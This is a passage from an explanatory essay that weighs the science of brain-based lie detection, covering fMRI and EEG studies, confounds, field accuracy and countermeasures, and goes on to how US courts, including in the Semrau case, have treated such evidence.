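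Those figures look far better than the 50.5% that human judges get from silent video. The developers trained on 86,586 pieces of film, but these showed only 32 faces. If we count one verdict per person, a result near 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 58% to 87%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add that a large enough neural network can memorize even randomly assigned labels, so fitting the examples is no evidence that the faces contain a sign of lying. The people in the film were also playing roles the researchers had assigned. A network trained on their faces may have learned what people look like when reciting someone else's life story, and it would have had no examples of nervous travelers giving their own names.

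## Does the brain signal come from lying or from what accompanies it?

Like the European border software, a brain scanner may be detecting something other than lying. Advocates read extra activity in the prefrontal cortex as a sign of the mental effort of lying. Critics accept that the activity occurs, but say it may come from conflict, the experimental task, or processes that also occur in truthful people, such as attention, memory and the anticipation of a reward.

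If the critics are right, an fMRI lie test works only where these other processes accompany lies. Lee and colleagues compare it to a pregnancy test, which detects a hormone, not pregnancy itself. The pregnancy test is very accurate in the general population but does badly among patients with cancers that raise the same hormone.

### From activity to a verdict

Neuroscientists usually give people a task and record which brain regions respond. Reverse inference runs the other way, from activity in a region to the mental process behind it. Applied to a suspect, the argument goes like this:

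1. When people lie in experiments, certain prefrontal regions become more active than when they tell the truth.
2. Those regions became more active when the suspect denied the burglary.
3. Therefore, the suspect was lying.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The argument would be valid if the regions became more active only when people lied, but Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen point out that a single region takes part in many mental processes, each of which draws on many regions.

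Poldrack (2006) acknowledges in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* that a reverse inference can still provide some information. The base-rate formula gives the amount. Suppose half of the answers are lies, and a region is active during 80% of lies and 60% of truthful answers. Activity there raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 57%. If the region were active during only 10% of truthful answers, the probability would rise to 89%. Poldrack later explained that activity in a region that responds to many processes is weak evidence for any one of them.

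*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the starting probability depends on the task. Researchers can fix the probability of a lie at 50% by telling participants to lie half the time, but nobody knows what it is in an interrogation.

An fMRI lie test based on the effort theory needs two reverse inferences, one from brain activity to effort and one from effort to lying. Researchers have made mistakes with the first kind of inference before. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, researchers in many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict because early experiments had linked the two. Later work showed that physical or mental effort activates the same area even without conflict.

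The second inference fails if honest people make the effort too. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen cite the neuroscientist Scott Grafton and his colleagues, who observe that many defendants hold back anger at the accusation and avoid blurting out everything they know. These defendants suppress a natural response, as liars do, but may be telling the truth.

### The same activity without a lie

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 28 comparisons of lying with truth-telling from 23 fMRI studies. The usual frontal and parietal regions and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the brain's surface, were active more consistently than chance would explain. No region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

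This agreement shows that the tasks have something in common, though it may not be deception. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* reports that an earlier review found 13 main regions linked to deception, ten of which are also involved in working memory, suppressing responses or switching between tasks. The effort theory predicts this overlap, but it also means that a truthful person doing something mentally demanding could produce much the same scan.

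Some of the overlap may come from the design of the experiments. In one early study, participants pressed the button for lying much more often than the button for telling the truth. Two analyses of the data classified individual answers with 78% and 88% accuracy, but a program could have achieved much of that by distinguishing a common button press from a rare one.

The hidden-number task has a different flaw. Hakun's team had three people each pick a number, then scanned them while they denied having picked it and while they looked at the numbers without answering. In both conditions, all three had more prefrontal and parietal activity for the chosen number, so the activity did not depend on lying. Picking the number may have been enough to make it stand out.

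Gamer and colleagues found that memory can also produce brain activity attributed to lying. Their participants memorized a banknote and a playing card, then pressed a button whenever any picture appeared, so they never had to lie. The memorized items still produced more activity than other items in the prefrontal and insular areas that earlier researchers had associated with lying.

These results change how we should read Langleben's comparison of the scanner with the polygraph, in which every participant hid a number. The neuroscientists who found the number in 24 of 28 people may have been picking out the one that stood out, which would make theirs a recognition test. A recognition test works well for finding a hidden number, but it would be a bad way to tell whether someone who admits to having handled a stolen ring is lying about how they got it.

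### When people lie by choice

In most fMRI studies of lying, researchers tell people when to lie. Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, let people decide for themselves. They scanned 35 people who won money for correctly predicting computerized coin flips and lost money for wrong predictions. The participants thought the study was testing whether people can foresee the future, and whether they do it better when their predictions are private.

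In some rounds, participants recorded their prediction before the coin flip and could not cheat. In others, they kept it to themselves and reported afterward whether they had been right. Since nobody can predict a fair coin, someone who reports far more than 50% correct is almost certainly lying some of the time. Fourteen people claimed to be right at least 69% of the time, and 84% on average. Greene and Paxton classified them as dishonest, the 14 people with the lowest scores, who averaged 52%, as honest, and the other seven as ambiguous. All 14 people in the honest group said afterward that they had noticed the chance to cheat.

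The team then compared rounds where cheating was possible with rounds where it was not:

| What the person reported when able to cheat | Extra activity in the honest group | Extra activity in the dishonest group |
|---|---|---|
| A win | Lower prefrontal cortex | Upper outer prefrontal cortex |
| A loss | None found | Several prefrontal areas, anterior cingulate, right parietal cortex |

The widest increase in brain activity therefore came when people who were willing to cheat told the truth and lost money. They took an average of 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have hidden and 611 milliseconds to report one they could not. Honest people took 556 and 580 milliseconds respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

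This is a serious problem for the effort theory. A detector built on it could flag these people when they decided to be honest. Medical Xpress' *Neuroimaging suggests that truthfulness requires no act of will for honest people* (2009) reports Greene's conclusion that brain-based lie detection would have to distinguish lying from the temptation to lie.

Greene and Paxton suggest three explanations for the brain activity in the dishonest group. People in this group may have been suppressing an honest answer when they lied, resisting temptation, or deciding each time whether to lie. Greene and Paxton think the last explanation may be the simplest, because activity rose both when people lied and when they refrained.

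The comparison is weakened because Greene and Paxton could not tell which reported wins were lies. Someone who reports 84% wins but is right half the time lies in about 34 rounds out of 100, so only about 40% of the reported wins are lies. The honest wins would dilute any signal from lying, so the lies may have produced more activity than the scans suggest. The result for truthful losses does not have this problem.

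Greene and Paxton also used reaction times and activity in these regions to estimate how often each person cheated, and accounted for 79% of the variation. I would not put much weight on this, because they started with 20 measurements per person for at most 35 people. In a group that small, 20 columns of random numbers would, on average, account for more than half the variation.

Later work suggests that the meaning of the signal depends on the person. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) discusses an experiment by Speer and colleagues in which people who usually cheated used mental control to be honest, while people who were usually honest used it to cheat. A follow-up by Speer's team, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, describes a continuum between the two. If the researchers are right, the same activity could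 indicate a lie in one suspect and a truthful answer in another, so an examiner would need to know whether a suspect was usually honest before interpreting the scan.

Money is also a confound. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices*, scanned 25 people playing an economic game. Dishonest choices produced more activity in the anterior insula and in the striatum, a deep structure that responds to rewards. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* describes an EEG experiment in which researchers promised a reward for successful deception. A brain wave associated with conflict showed the reverse of its usual pattern, and the researchers suggested that participants had come to see the lie as the correct answer.

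### Two games with the same payoffs

Lee and colleagues measured how much of a lie detector's success comes from such confounds. The 33 people who played their money game, about 21 years old on average, also played a control game with the same choices and payoffs. Instead of claiming that one option would earn the partner more, the player sent a message such as "I prefer that you choose option A." A player could push for the larger sum in both games, but only the first required a false claim about the money. (A stated preference can be insincere too, but nobody can check it against the payoffs.)

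People recommended the selfish option 54.6% of the time when the wording made it a lie and 61.9% when it did not. The people who lied most were not necessarily the most selfish in the control game, so lying did not simply reflect selfishness.

The researchers then took the classifier they had trained on lies and truths and used it on scans from the control game, where it had to tell selfish messages from generous ones:

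| | Lies and truths | Selfish and generous messages, no lying |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged images, accuracy | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Single rounds, AUC | 56.6% | 55.4% |

Neither gap was statistically significant. For the averaged images, the difference was 26 players out of 33 versus 23. A real difference could be missed in a sample that small, so these figures alone do not prove that the classifier was detecting only selfishness. But when Lee's team tested it on a mix of lies and selfish messages that were not lies, it told them apart no better than chance.

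The classifier's signal was some mixture of lying and whatever the two games shared, such as self-interest, guessing what the partner will do, or discomfort at breaking a social norm. Someone who answers truthfully because the truth suits them could score as a liar.

### Removing the selfishness

Lee's team tried to remove the shared signal with dual-goal tuning, which adjusts the classifier to predict lies while doing no better than chance at predicting selfish choices in the control game.

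The researchers first measure how each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the control game. These values form a selfishness pattern, which they then partly subtract from the classifier's weights:

new weights = old weights − λ × overlap × selfishness pattern

The overlap measures how closely the old weights match the selfishness pattern. The researchers set λ so that the new classifier can't predict selfish choices in people it wasn't trained on.

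Suppose a brain has two voxels and a classifier gives them weights of 3 and 1. A selfish choice raises the activity in both voxels by 1, which adds 4 to the score even without a lie. A selfish lie raises the first voxel by 2 and the second by 1, which adds 7. The selfishness pattern is (1, 1), and its overlap with the weights is (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 2. With λ at 1, subtracting twice the pattern from the weights gives new weights of 1 and −1. A selfish choice now adds nothing to the score, and the selfish lie adds 1.

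Simpler ways of removing the confound did worse. When the team dropped voxels that responded to selfishness, they also lost information about lying, because the same voxels often responded to both. Labeling all the control-game messages as truths, or statistically removing variation linked to the control game, also reduced the confound only by making the classifier less accurate.

After dual-goal tuning, the AUC for single lies was almost unchanged at 56.0%, and the classifier's scores no longer tracked selfish choices. The classifier could also now distinguish lies from selfish messages that were not lies, which no other version could do. Its AUC on this harder test was 53.3%, so something in the scans does separate lying from selfishness, but only slightly. If the scores for both kinds of message follow bell curves of equal width, a verdict on a single message would be right about 52% of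 the time.

If the noise in each round is independent, averaging 20 rounds of each kind should turn an AUC of 56.6% into an accuracy of about 77% at telling the two averaged images apart, close to the 78.8% that Lee's team observed. The same calculation for 53.3% gives about 64%, a rough estimate of how well the corrected classifier would tell a person's lies from their selfish but honest messages if someone had already sorted the messages into two groups.

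The team also moved a small sphere of 33 voxels through the brain to see which areas could predict lies on their own. The left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the head, predicted lies well, but only before the correction, so its success seems to have come entirely from confounds. The superior frontal gyrus, along the top of the frontal lobe, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex still predicted lies after the correction. Advocates of the effort theory would expect both areas to do so.

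Lee and colleagues do not claim that the remaining signal is unique to deception. It might come from evaluating whether a message is true, which players had to do only in the first game. The correction also removes only what the control game contains, so it cannot remove the effects of fear of prison or a vivid memory of a crime scene, which neither game involved.

### Where the labels come from

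Each of these lie detectors depends on researchers first deciding which scans show a lie. They judge this from behavior and its setting, such as the participant's instructions, the payoffs on the screen or an improbable run of wins. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen note that pattern classifiers have the same problem, because they also need an independent way to tell lies from truths. A scanner may measure something closer to the mechanism of lying than a polygraph does, but if the behavior used to label the scans is ambiguous, the meaning of the scans is ambiguous too.

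*Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* combines 45 studies, and in at least 26 of them participants lied on instruction. A scan labeled "lie" in those studies might equally be labeled "followed an instruction to give the wrong answer". A few of the other studies did not ask participants to lie at all, and in two of these, participants judged lies told by other people.

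A true statement can be hard to label because it can be used to deceive. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen imagine someone who asks their partner who they had dinner with last night. The partner sarcastically replies that it was with a lover, which is true but sounds like a joke. A researcher who labels answers by whether they are true would label this one honest. Lee's team partly avoided this problem by telling players that partners usually follow the advice they receive, which gave players little reason to deceive by telling the truth.

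A brain measure can predict well in the setting where researchers developed it and still not track the thing they named it after. In emotion research, *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* tested an established brain measure of negative emotion on data from 730 people. The measure's readings rose when people felt bad, as expected, but rose further when they reinterpreted the situation, which should make people feel better.

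### An experiment that could settle it

Advocates can reply that scientists routinely measure and remove confounds. *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that some researchers have taken Poldrack's criticism too far by treating every reverse inference as invalid. Lee's result supports the advocates' reply, since a small signal remained after the team removed one confound. Research in other areas has also shown that a brain signature can work in new groups of people. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* tested four signatures of thinking about oneself or other people on seven independent samples, and their average accuracy at telling two conditions apart ranged from 77% to 98%. Lee's team, however, tested its classifier only on people from its own experiment.

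A convincing experiment would let people choose whether to lie, keep an independent record of which answers were lies, and include truthful answers that share each suspected confound:

| Truthful answer | What it shares with many lies |
|---|---|
| One that takes work to remember | Mental effort |
| One that costs money when a lie would have paid | Temptation, and deciding whether to lie |
| One that earns the larger payment | Reward and self-interest |
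| One about an object the person has handled | Memory and attention |
| One about something frightening or shameful | Emotion |

The researchers would have to vary these conditions independently of one another and of lying. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* similarly calls for manipulating the cognitive, motivational and emotional sides of deception separately. The researchers would then fix the classifier's weights and cutoff, and other laboratories would test it on new people.

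If the classifier scored lies well above every kind of truthful answer, advocates could fairly claim to have found a signal of lying, or at least one that no known confound explains. If it scored lies no higher than truthful answers from people who were tempted to lie, it would be detecting the decision whether to lie rather than the lie itself, and an honest suspect with something embarrassing to hide may face that decision too.

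## Does laboratory accuracy hold in real cases and with uncooperative people?

Passing such an experiment would show only that a classifier works on volunteers, who follow instructions and go home whatever the scan shows. A suspect has far more to lose and may ignore the instructions. Researchers have some evidence about how much these differences matter, but they know much less about accuracy in real cases. Experiments with people who tried to beat the tests are mostly evidence against brain measurements.

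### How volunteers differ from suspects

In most experiments, participants lie because the researchers they are supposed to deceive told them to. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, say that this severely limits how far the results apply to real life. One remedy is to let participants choose when to lie, as in Lee's money game. Another, which Langleben's group used in 2005, is to have one team member give the instruction to lie and keep that member apart from the rest of the team, so that the participant seems to be deceiving the others. Neither remedy has shown how much the instruction matters, because experiments with chosen and instructed lies differ in too many other ways.

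Participants also risk very little. In some experiments, they hid a playing card for a cash reward. Critics argue that lying about a real crime should produce different brain activity, and Langleben and Moriarty think that only experiments that vary the risks and benefits directly can settle this. The few results on incentives show little effect. Incentives made no significant difference in the polygraph experiments Honts reviewed, and a study of the Complex Trial Protocol found that money did not affect the P300, though a cash prize is not comparable to the threat of prison.

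Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues put social pressure on participants in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019). They told participants that the main experimenter did not know their secret number and would look for it in their brain scans from another room. She actually knew the number and was in the control room. All the participants believed the story, which probably made them try harder, but they had nothing to lose if she found the number.

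A third difference is how well the person knows the details of the crime. *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants, unlike real burglars, went over their instructions several times and had to pass a quiz on them before the brain-wave test. The researchers did this to match an earlier study and admit that it bears little resemblance to real life.

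Briefing participants on the crime may affect the results. Winograd (2013), in *Information Exposure, Presentation Modality, and Cognitive Mechanisms of Countermeasures*, found that guilty participants who had been exposed to the crime details beforehand were easier to detect, although this was only a trend. Innocent participants who had learned the same details could not be distinguished from guilty ones. There was also some evidence that a detail central to a mock crime produced a clearer brain response than a peripheral one, even when people remembered both equally well. A laboratory test that uses one central, well-rehearsed item is therefore likely to do better than a police test that has to use details the newspapers did not report.

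Most participants are young and healthy. Hsu's averaged 24.5 years old, and Langleben's and Lee's were younger. Langleben and Moriarty report that the brain differences between lying and truth-telling seem unaffected by gender, handedness and language, but they want researchers to examine the effects of age, illness and culture.

The New Zealand study of brain fingerprinting gives the most direct comparison of students with offenders. Counting everyone tested, the team reached a correct verdict for 87% of the students but only 47% of the men on parole. Each group had one wrong verdict, so most of the gap came from parolees for whom the test gave no verdict.

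Laboratory researchers usually leave people who do not perform the test properly out of their figures. Rosenfeld's team dropped six of 39 students because they blinked too much or failed to follow instructions, and Hsu's team dropped three of 23 participants because they pressed no button on more than half of the trials. Excluding them is reasonable in an experiment, but the police cannot replace a suspect who is unsuitable for the test.

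### How confessions hide errors

To measure accuracy in real cases, researchers need to know who was guilty. They often rely on confessions, but many suspects confess because they have just failed the test. If the test wrongly clears a culprit, the examiner has no reason to press for a confession, and the error may never be discovered.

Suppose the police investigate 200 burglaries, each with two suspects, one of whom is guilty. The examiner tests the two in random order, stops when one fails, and interrogates that person. The test is right 80% of the time for guilty and innocent people alike. Half of the guilty people who fail confess, and nobody else does.

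In 100 burglaries, the examiner tests the guilty suspect first. Eighty fail, and 40 of them confess. In the other 100, the examiner tests the innocent suspect first. Eighty pass, so the examiner then tests the guilty suspects in those 80 cases, of whom 64 fail and 32 confess. Each of these confessions also shows that the person tested first was innocent.

| Verdict | All tests | Tests that a confession confirms |
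|---|---|---|
| Guilty person fails | 144 | 72 |
| Guilty person passes | 36 | 0 |
| Innocent person passes | 96 | 32 |
| Innocent person fails | 24 | 0 |
| **Share correct** | **80%** | **100%** |

A researcher who studies only the confirmed cases finds 104 verdicts, all correct, although the test was wrong 60 times out of 300. Even if the examiner tossed a coin instead of reading the charts, every confirmed verdict would still be correct, though there would be fewer confessions.

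Having a second examiner score the charts without knowing the outcome does not remove the bias. The confessions came from people whose charts had already looked deceptive to the first examiner, so the second sees an unusually clear set. False confessions add to the bias, because an innocent person who fails the test and then confesses is recorded as a guilty person whom the test caught.

Real cases are less extreme than this example. Some culprits confess before they are tested, and the police sometimes find other evidence against someone who passed. Researchers therefore learn of some errors, but nobody knows what share.

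The polygraph has produced better results in field studies than in experiments. This may be because high stakes make reactions clearer, or because field studies miss more of the test's errors. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The New Zealand tests on parolees mostly avoid the problem because the men had confessed to their crimes before the brain-wave test, so its result could not have influenced their confessions. But the men had less reason than a suspect to hide what they knew.

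### Brain-wave tests in the field

When Rosenfeld's team reviewed P300 tests in 2004, it knew of only one published field study, by Miyake, Mizutani and Yamahura in 1993. In that study, accuracy was close to chance, while many laboratory studies claimed 85% to 95%. One field study is not enough to reject the method.

Police in Japan have the most practical experience of testing for concealed knowledge. According to Hsu and colleagues, Japan was still the only country using the Concealed Information Test systematically as of 2019. Its police record bodily reactions such as sweating instead of brain waves, and Langleben and Moriarty note that its courts admit polygraph evidence. The police run thousands of tests a year, so the method is workable as a routine, but we can't tell from the number of tests how often the results are wrong. That would require knowing who was guilty from evidence other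 than the test.

The boldest claims about the field are those for brain fingerprinting. Farwell and colleagues divide their 76 error-free tests into four studies:

| Study | Knowledge tested | What participants had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| CIA study | Events in their own lives, including some felonies | Nothing substantial |
| Real crimes | Details of real crimes | In some cases the death penalty or life in prison, in others a $100,000 reward for beating the test |
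| FBI agents | FBI procedures, acronyms and training | No reward or penalty described |
| Bomb makers | Expertise in explosives | No reward or penalty described |

Only the second study combined real crimes with serious consequences. The last two tested professional knowledge, which an FBI agent may use every day, so they provide little evidence about whether a burglar remembers the color of a drawer. Their one advantage over studies that rely on confessions is that the researchers can check who works for the FBI without using the test.

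There are also too few tests to support the claim that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 tests without an error. Farwell's team says that any method fit for field use should have an error rate below 5% in every individual study. Each study would need 59 error-free tests to show this, and these four average 19.

The team reports a median "statistical confidence" of 99.9% for its verdicts. This figure comes from the bootstrap and measures how consistently one person's recordings fit the verdict, not how often the verdicts are correct. If an innocent person has read about the murder weapon, their brain may respond to it very consistently, and the test will then give a wrong verdict with high statistical confidence.

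The two false positives in New Zealand also count against Farwell's claim. He has a commercial interest in it, since the 2012 paper gives his affiliation as Government Works and Brainwave Science, and he has patents in the field. None of this proves the reported results wrong, but it makes independent testing more important. Farwell's team had planned a fifth study that would have tested some of the people from the real-crimes study with the rival Complex Trial Protocol. It would have been a rare direct comparison, but the team stopped it, citing scientific and ethical reasons.

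### People who try to beat the test

In its 2003 review, the National Research Council called countermeasures a serious threat to the polygraph, because people can deliberately alter every bodily reaction it records. Hsu and colleagues cite 1996 research in which both physical and mental countermeasures worked against a Concealed Information Test that used polygraph measures. Brain measurements would have a major advantage if they were harder to manipulate. The council thought brain-wave measurements were promising but warned that nobody knew whether simple countermeasures would defeat them.

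Rosenfeld, who pioneered the P300 test, and colleagues tested whether countermeasures could defeat it. In their first experiment, three groups of 11 students took a test with six crime items mixed together. The test caught nine of the 11 guilty students who took it normally but only two of the 11 who used a countermeasure. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

In the second experiment, the same people took a test with a single crime item in three successive weeks. The test detected guilty knowledge in 92% of them in the first week and 50% in the second, when they used a countermeasure. Their reaction times that week could have shown an examiner that they were cheating, even when the test missed their guilty knowledge. In the third week they stopped using the countermeasure and their reaction times looked normal again, but the test still detected guilty knowledge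 in only 58%.

The second week may have changed how they responded to the test. If so, an examiner would also have to know whether a suspect had practiced.

Rosenfeld's group responded with the Complex Trial Protocol. Farwell's team, which is unsympathetic to the group's work, calculates that the protocol's overall error rate across a series of studies was 15% without countermeasures and 29% with them. The team also calculates that the methods in Rosenfeld's 2004 experiments missed 35% of guilty people without countermeasures and 67% with them.

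Countermeasures therefore seem to reduce the newer protocol's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, compared with 32 for the older ones. The comparison is rough because these averages cover different experiments, but it suggests that the redesign helped. Countermeasures still nearly doubled the newer protocol's error rate. Farwell's team reports that countermeasures had no effect on brain fingerprinting, but the team tested them in only one of its four studies and did not teach them to anyone whose life or freedom was at stake.

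In a dissertation from Rosenfeld's laboratory, Winograd investigated what produces the P300 brain response when people use countermeasures. Several countermeasures that differed in complexity and meaningfulness had the same effect on the response, and Winograd suggests that simple recognition is responsible. If that holds up, future tests may not need a separate defense against each countermeasure.

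fMRI has not proved safer. In 2011 Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Lying in the scanner*, reported the first direct test of countermeasures against fMRI lie detection. Hsu's team followed with a purely mental countermeasure, which would be harder for an examiner to notice. Their 20 participants each completed three versions of the test: one in which no number had any special meaning for them, one in which they hid a number, and one in which they hid a number and used the countermeasure.

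| Source | Test | Measure | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganis and colleagues | fMRI, the person's own date of birth | Accuracy | 100% | 33% |
| Hsu and colleagues | fMRI, average of seven chosen brain regions | AUC | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Hsu and colleagues | fMRI, whole brain, classifier trained on each condition | AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Hsu and colleagues | fMRI, whole brain, classifier trained only on people not using countermeasures | AUC | 0.79 | 0.73 |

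The third row is the most encouraging for advocates because it suggests that a classifier using data from the whole brain can still detect concealed knowledge when people use a countermeasure. But that classifier was trained on people using the same countermeasure. An examiner may not know which countermeasure a suspect will use, so the conditions in the last row are closer to police work.

The drop from 0.79 to 0.73 was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 20 participants could easily have missed a real effect. The effect on verdicts looks more serious. With the cutoff set to flag 20% of people without the knowledge, the whole-brain classifier caught 65% of those hiding a number normally but 42% of those using the countermeasure.

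Participants always used the countermeasure in the last version, so boredom or repetition might have weakened the signal. Hsu's team compared the earlier and later parts of each version and found no sign of this. Responses were not significantly slower overall with the countermeasure, so reaction times might not reveal it. Participants were hiding a number they had learned minutes earlier, and the result might differ for a memory of a violent crime.

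Rissman and a team at Stanford tested whether people could also fool an fMRI classifier for recognized faces. Stanford News' *Stanford scientists show fMRI memory detectors can be easily fooled* reports that once people had learned to deceive the classifier, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. Participants found it easier to invent memories for new faces than to suppress memories of faces from the day before. This fits Rissman's earlier finding that the classifier responds to the experience of remembering, which people can partly control by choosing what to think about while looking at a face.

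### What a proper trial would need

In *Castles in the Sky?* (2026), Rustad and Brennen review about 20 years of research on fMRI lie detection and conclude that fMRI is not suited to detecting lies. They base this conclusion on the method's current accuracy, on doubts about the reliability of fMRI itself and about using group results to judge one lie by one person, and on how easily an uncooperative person can use countermeasures.

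Langleben and Moriarty proposed publicly funded clinical trials that could show whether fMRI lie detection can do better. They describe the method as stuck between the first two phases of such trials because the start-ups selling it lacked the means to run a large third-phase trial. Some of the trials would vary the people but not the type of lie, and others would vary the lie and its risks but not the people. Researchers would also test the effects of countermeasures, common medications and cognitive status, and compare the scanner directly with the polygraph.

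One proposal is to include 30 to 100 participants in each study, with a few liars among a larger number of honest people. The mixture matters because the chance that a flagged person is lying depends on the proportion of liars in the group.

A study with a realistic proportion of liars may include too few to measure sensitivity precisely, however. If one participant in ten is lying, a study of 100 people includes only ten liars, and catching nine of them would be consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Researchers could instead recruit equal numbers of liars and truthful people, measure sensitivity and specificity more precisely, and then use the base-rate formula to work out what a flag would mean in a real population. They would have to keep the examiners unaware of the proportions, since expecting half the people to be lying might affect their judgment.

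Langleben and Moriarty estimate the cost in the millions of dollars, far less than that of the average late-stage drug trial. But money alone may not be enough. Congress provided $5 million in the 2004 and 2005 defense budgets for a deception detection center at the University of South Carolina, and by 2012 Langleben and Moriarty could find no peer-reviewed publications on lie detection from it.

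They also argue that these trials can go ahead before scientists know whether the brain has a pattern specific to lying. Doctors prescribe antidepressants without knowing exactly how they work, and a lie detector might likewise be useful before anyone understands it. The comparison is fair for cooperative people, but a suspect may try to defeat the test, a problem that doesn't arise in treating depression. As with airport X-ray screening, a trial would cover only the countermeasures its participants tried.

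Even a large mock-crime trial would not show how accurate a test is in real cases. To measure that, researchers would have to test suspects during real investigations and keep the results from detectives, so that nobody confessed because of a failed test. They would then wait for independent evidence, such as DNA or video, and count every test, including inconclusive and unfinished ones. Some cases would never be solved, and the solved ones might be easier than average, but a wrong test result would be as likely to come to light as a correct one.

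## Why courts have excluded brain-based lie detection

Nobody has run a trial that shows how accurate brain-based lie detection is in real cases, so judges must decide whether to admit a scan without knowing this. US judges have usually excluded the scans. Better evidence would remove some of their reasons, but others would apply even to a perfect lie detector.

### The rules for expert evidence

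The older US rule for admitting scientific evidence comes from a 1923 case about lie detection. James Frye, convicted of murder in Washington, argued that the jury should have heard about a blood pressure test that supposedly showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court held that a scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field, and that this test, a forerunner of the polygraph, had not. Some states still use the Frye standard, under which the judge mainly asks what the relevant scientists think of a method.

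In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts. The case, Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, was about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Under Daubert, the judge decides whether the expert's method is scientifically valid and whether it fits the facts of the case. The Court suggested four things to consider:

- whether scientists can test the method and have done so
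- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Judges can weigh these factors flexibly, so a method may be weak on one of them and still be admissible.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets every requirement, and it requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method (Trial Magazine, 2025). Federal judges were already supposed to apply that burden of proof, but some had been leaving it to juries to decide whether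 an expert had enough data. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the law professor Daniel Capra, describes the six years of work on the amendment by a committee for which he was the reporter.

William & Mary's *2023 Amendment* quotes the committee's proposed 2021 note on the change, which advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty. That advice is relevant to the brain-scan testimony described below.

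Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even reliable evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof.

### Who judges credibility

The Supreme Court's main decision on lie detectors is United States v. Scheffer (1998). Edward Scheffer was an airman who worked as an informant for Air Force investigators. A urine test showed methamphetamine, but an Air Force polygraph examiner found no sign of deception when he denied using drugs since enlisting. His court-martial never heard this result because military rules bar polygraph evidence. Scheffer argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defense, and lost eight to one.

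Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned mainly that a complete ban on polygraph evidence was not arbitrary, because scientists and courts disagreed about whether the polygraph is reliable. He also argued that judging credibility is the jury's job, that jurors might defer to a machine that seems infallible, and that disputes over the test would distract them from the question of guilt.

Only four of the nine justices supported these additional arguments. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three others agreed that Scheffer should lose, but Kennedy thought the first four justices underestimated jurors in their argument about the jury's role. He also found it inconsistent for the government to call the polygraph unreliable in court while relying on it heavily for security decisions. A majority of the Supreme Court has therefore never supported the argument about the jury, although lower courts have used it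 to exclude brain scans.

### Three scans of Lorne Semrau

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that arranged psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Federal prosecutors said he had told his staff to bill for visits under a higher-paying code than the psychiatrists had marked. They also accused him of charging separately for a test of involuntary movements that should have been billed as part of a regular visit. Semrau said the codes were confusing and he had followed the advice of the insurer that handled the claims.

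The case depended largely on what Semrau had intended, so his lawyer wanted evidence that his denials were honest. Laken of Cephos agreed to scan him and testify without charge, but acknowledged that he and his company could profit if courts began to admit such evidence.

Magistrate Judge Tu Pham heard two days of pretrial testimony on the dispute in May 2010 and set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010). The questions about the charges appeared on a screen, each with an instruction to lie or to tell the truth. One asked whether Semrau had used the better-paid code to defraud Medicare. Answering "no" would be true if he was innocent and a lie if he was guilty. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, Cephos compared activity in three brain regions under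 the two instructions. More activity when Semrau denied the fraud would mean that the denials were lies.

| Scan | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2009, first | Billing codes | Not deceptive |
| December 30, 2009, second | Movement tests | Deceptive |
| January 12, 2010 | Movement tests again, with shorter questions | Not deceptive |

Semrau had complained of tiredness and long questions on the first day, so Laken blamed fatigue for the second result and ran the third scan. Laken concluded that Semrau was telling the truth about both subjects.

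At the hearing, the prosecutor read out questions from the first scan and asked whether Semrau had answered each one truthfully. Laken said he didn't know. He could say only that Semrau had been truthful "overall", and he agreed that some answers might have been lies. He could not say what proportion of the questions Semrau could have lied about and still passed. He recalled a man who had failed a similar test and later admitted to lying on one question out of 20, but he did not claim to know what that proved.

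Semrau was 63, and Laken's studies had included only people aged 18 to 50. Laken testified that he had seen no effect of age within that range but acknowledged that nobody knew how the method worked at 63.

Laken also conceded that a scan shows at most whether people believe what they are saying during the test. The billing had taken place six to eight years earlier. If Semrau had known then that the bills were false but had since persuaded himself that they were proper, he could pass the test and still be guilty of fraud. Laken knew of no research on the effect of a "long-term lie".

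### The 6% figure

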